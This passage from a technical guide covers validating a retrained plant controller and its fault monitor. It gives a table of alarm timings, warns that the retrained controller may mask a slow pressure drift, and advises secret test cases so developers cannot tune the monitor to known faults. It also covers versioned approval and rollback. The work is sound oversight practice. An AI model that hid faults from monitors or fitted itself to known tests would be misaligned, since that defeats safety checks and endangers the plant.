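|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure suddenly reads 1.2 bar low | Alarm after 1 minute | Alarm after 1 minute | Pass |
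| Pressure reading drifts by 0.05 bar an hour | Alarm after 9 hours | Alarm after 17 hours | Investigate |
| Hydrogen vent loses capacity over 10 minutes | Alarm after 8.5 minutes | No alarm | Fail |
| Cooling water 3 K warmer, no fault | No alarm | Alarm | Count false alarms on new normal runs |

In the drift case, the alarm still comes before the trip at 20 hours, but the margin has shrunk from 11 hours to 3, which a pass/fail result would not show. The retrained controller may be masking the drift more thoroughly, and a slightly faster drift might go undetected until the trip.

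Developers may tune a monitor to a known set of faults and seeds, so after every change testers should also run some new ones and keep them from the developers until the tests are finished.

The Tennessee Eastman simulator would take about a minute to run 60 cases of four hours each, so even a controller that retrains every night could be tested on all of them. But each version would be replaced before it could complete a month of shadow operation. The plant would have to keep each version unchanged for a fixed period, such as three months, and install updates on a schedule.

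The plant should approve the controller and monitor as a pair and keep the previous pair ready to reinstall. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they could return to their current model if a new one did not work. The old pair's test results still apply only if the plant has not changed in the meantime. If engineers replaced a valve while the new pair was running, they need to repeat the tests that involve that valve before they rely on the old pair again.
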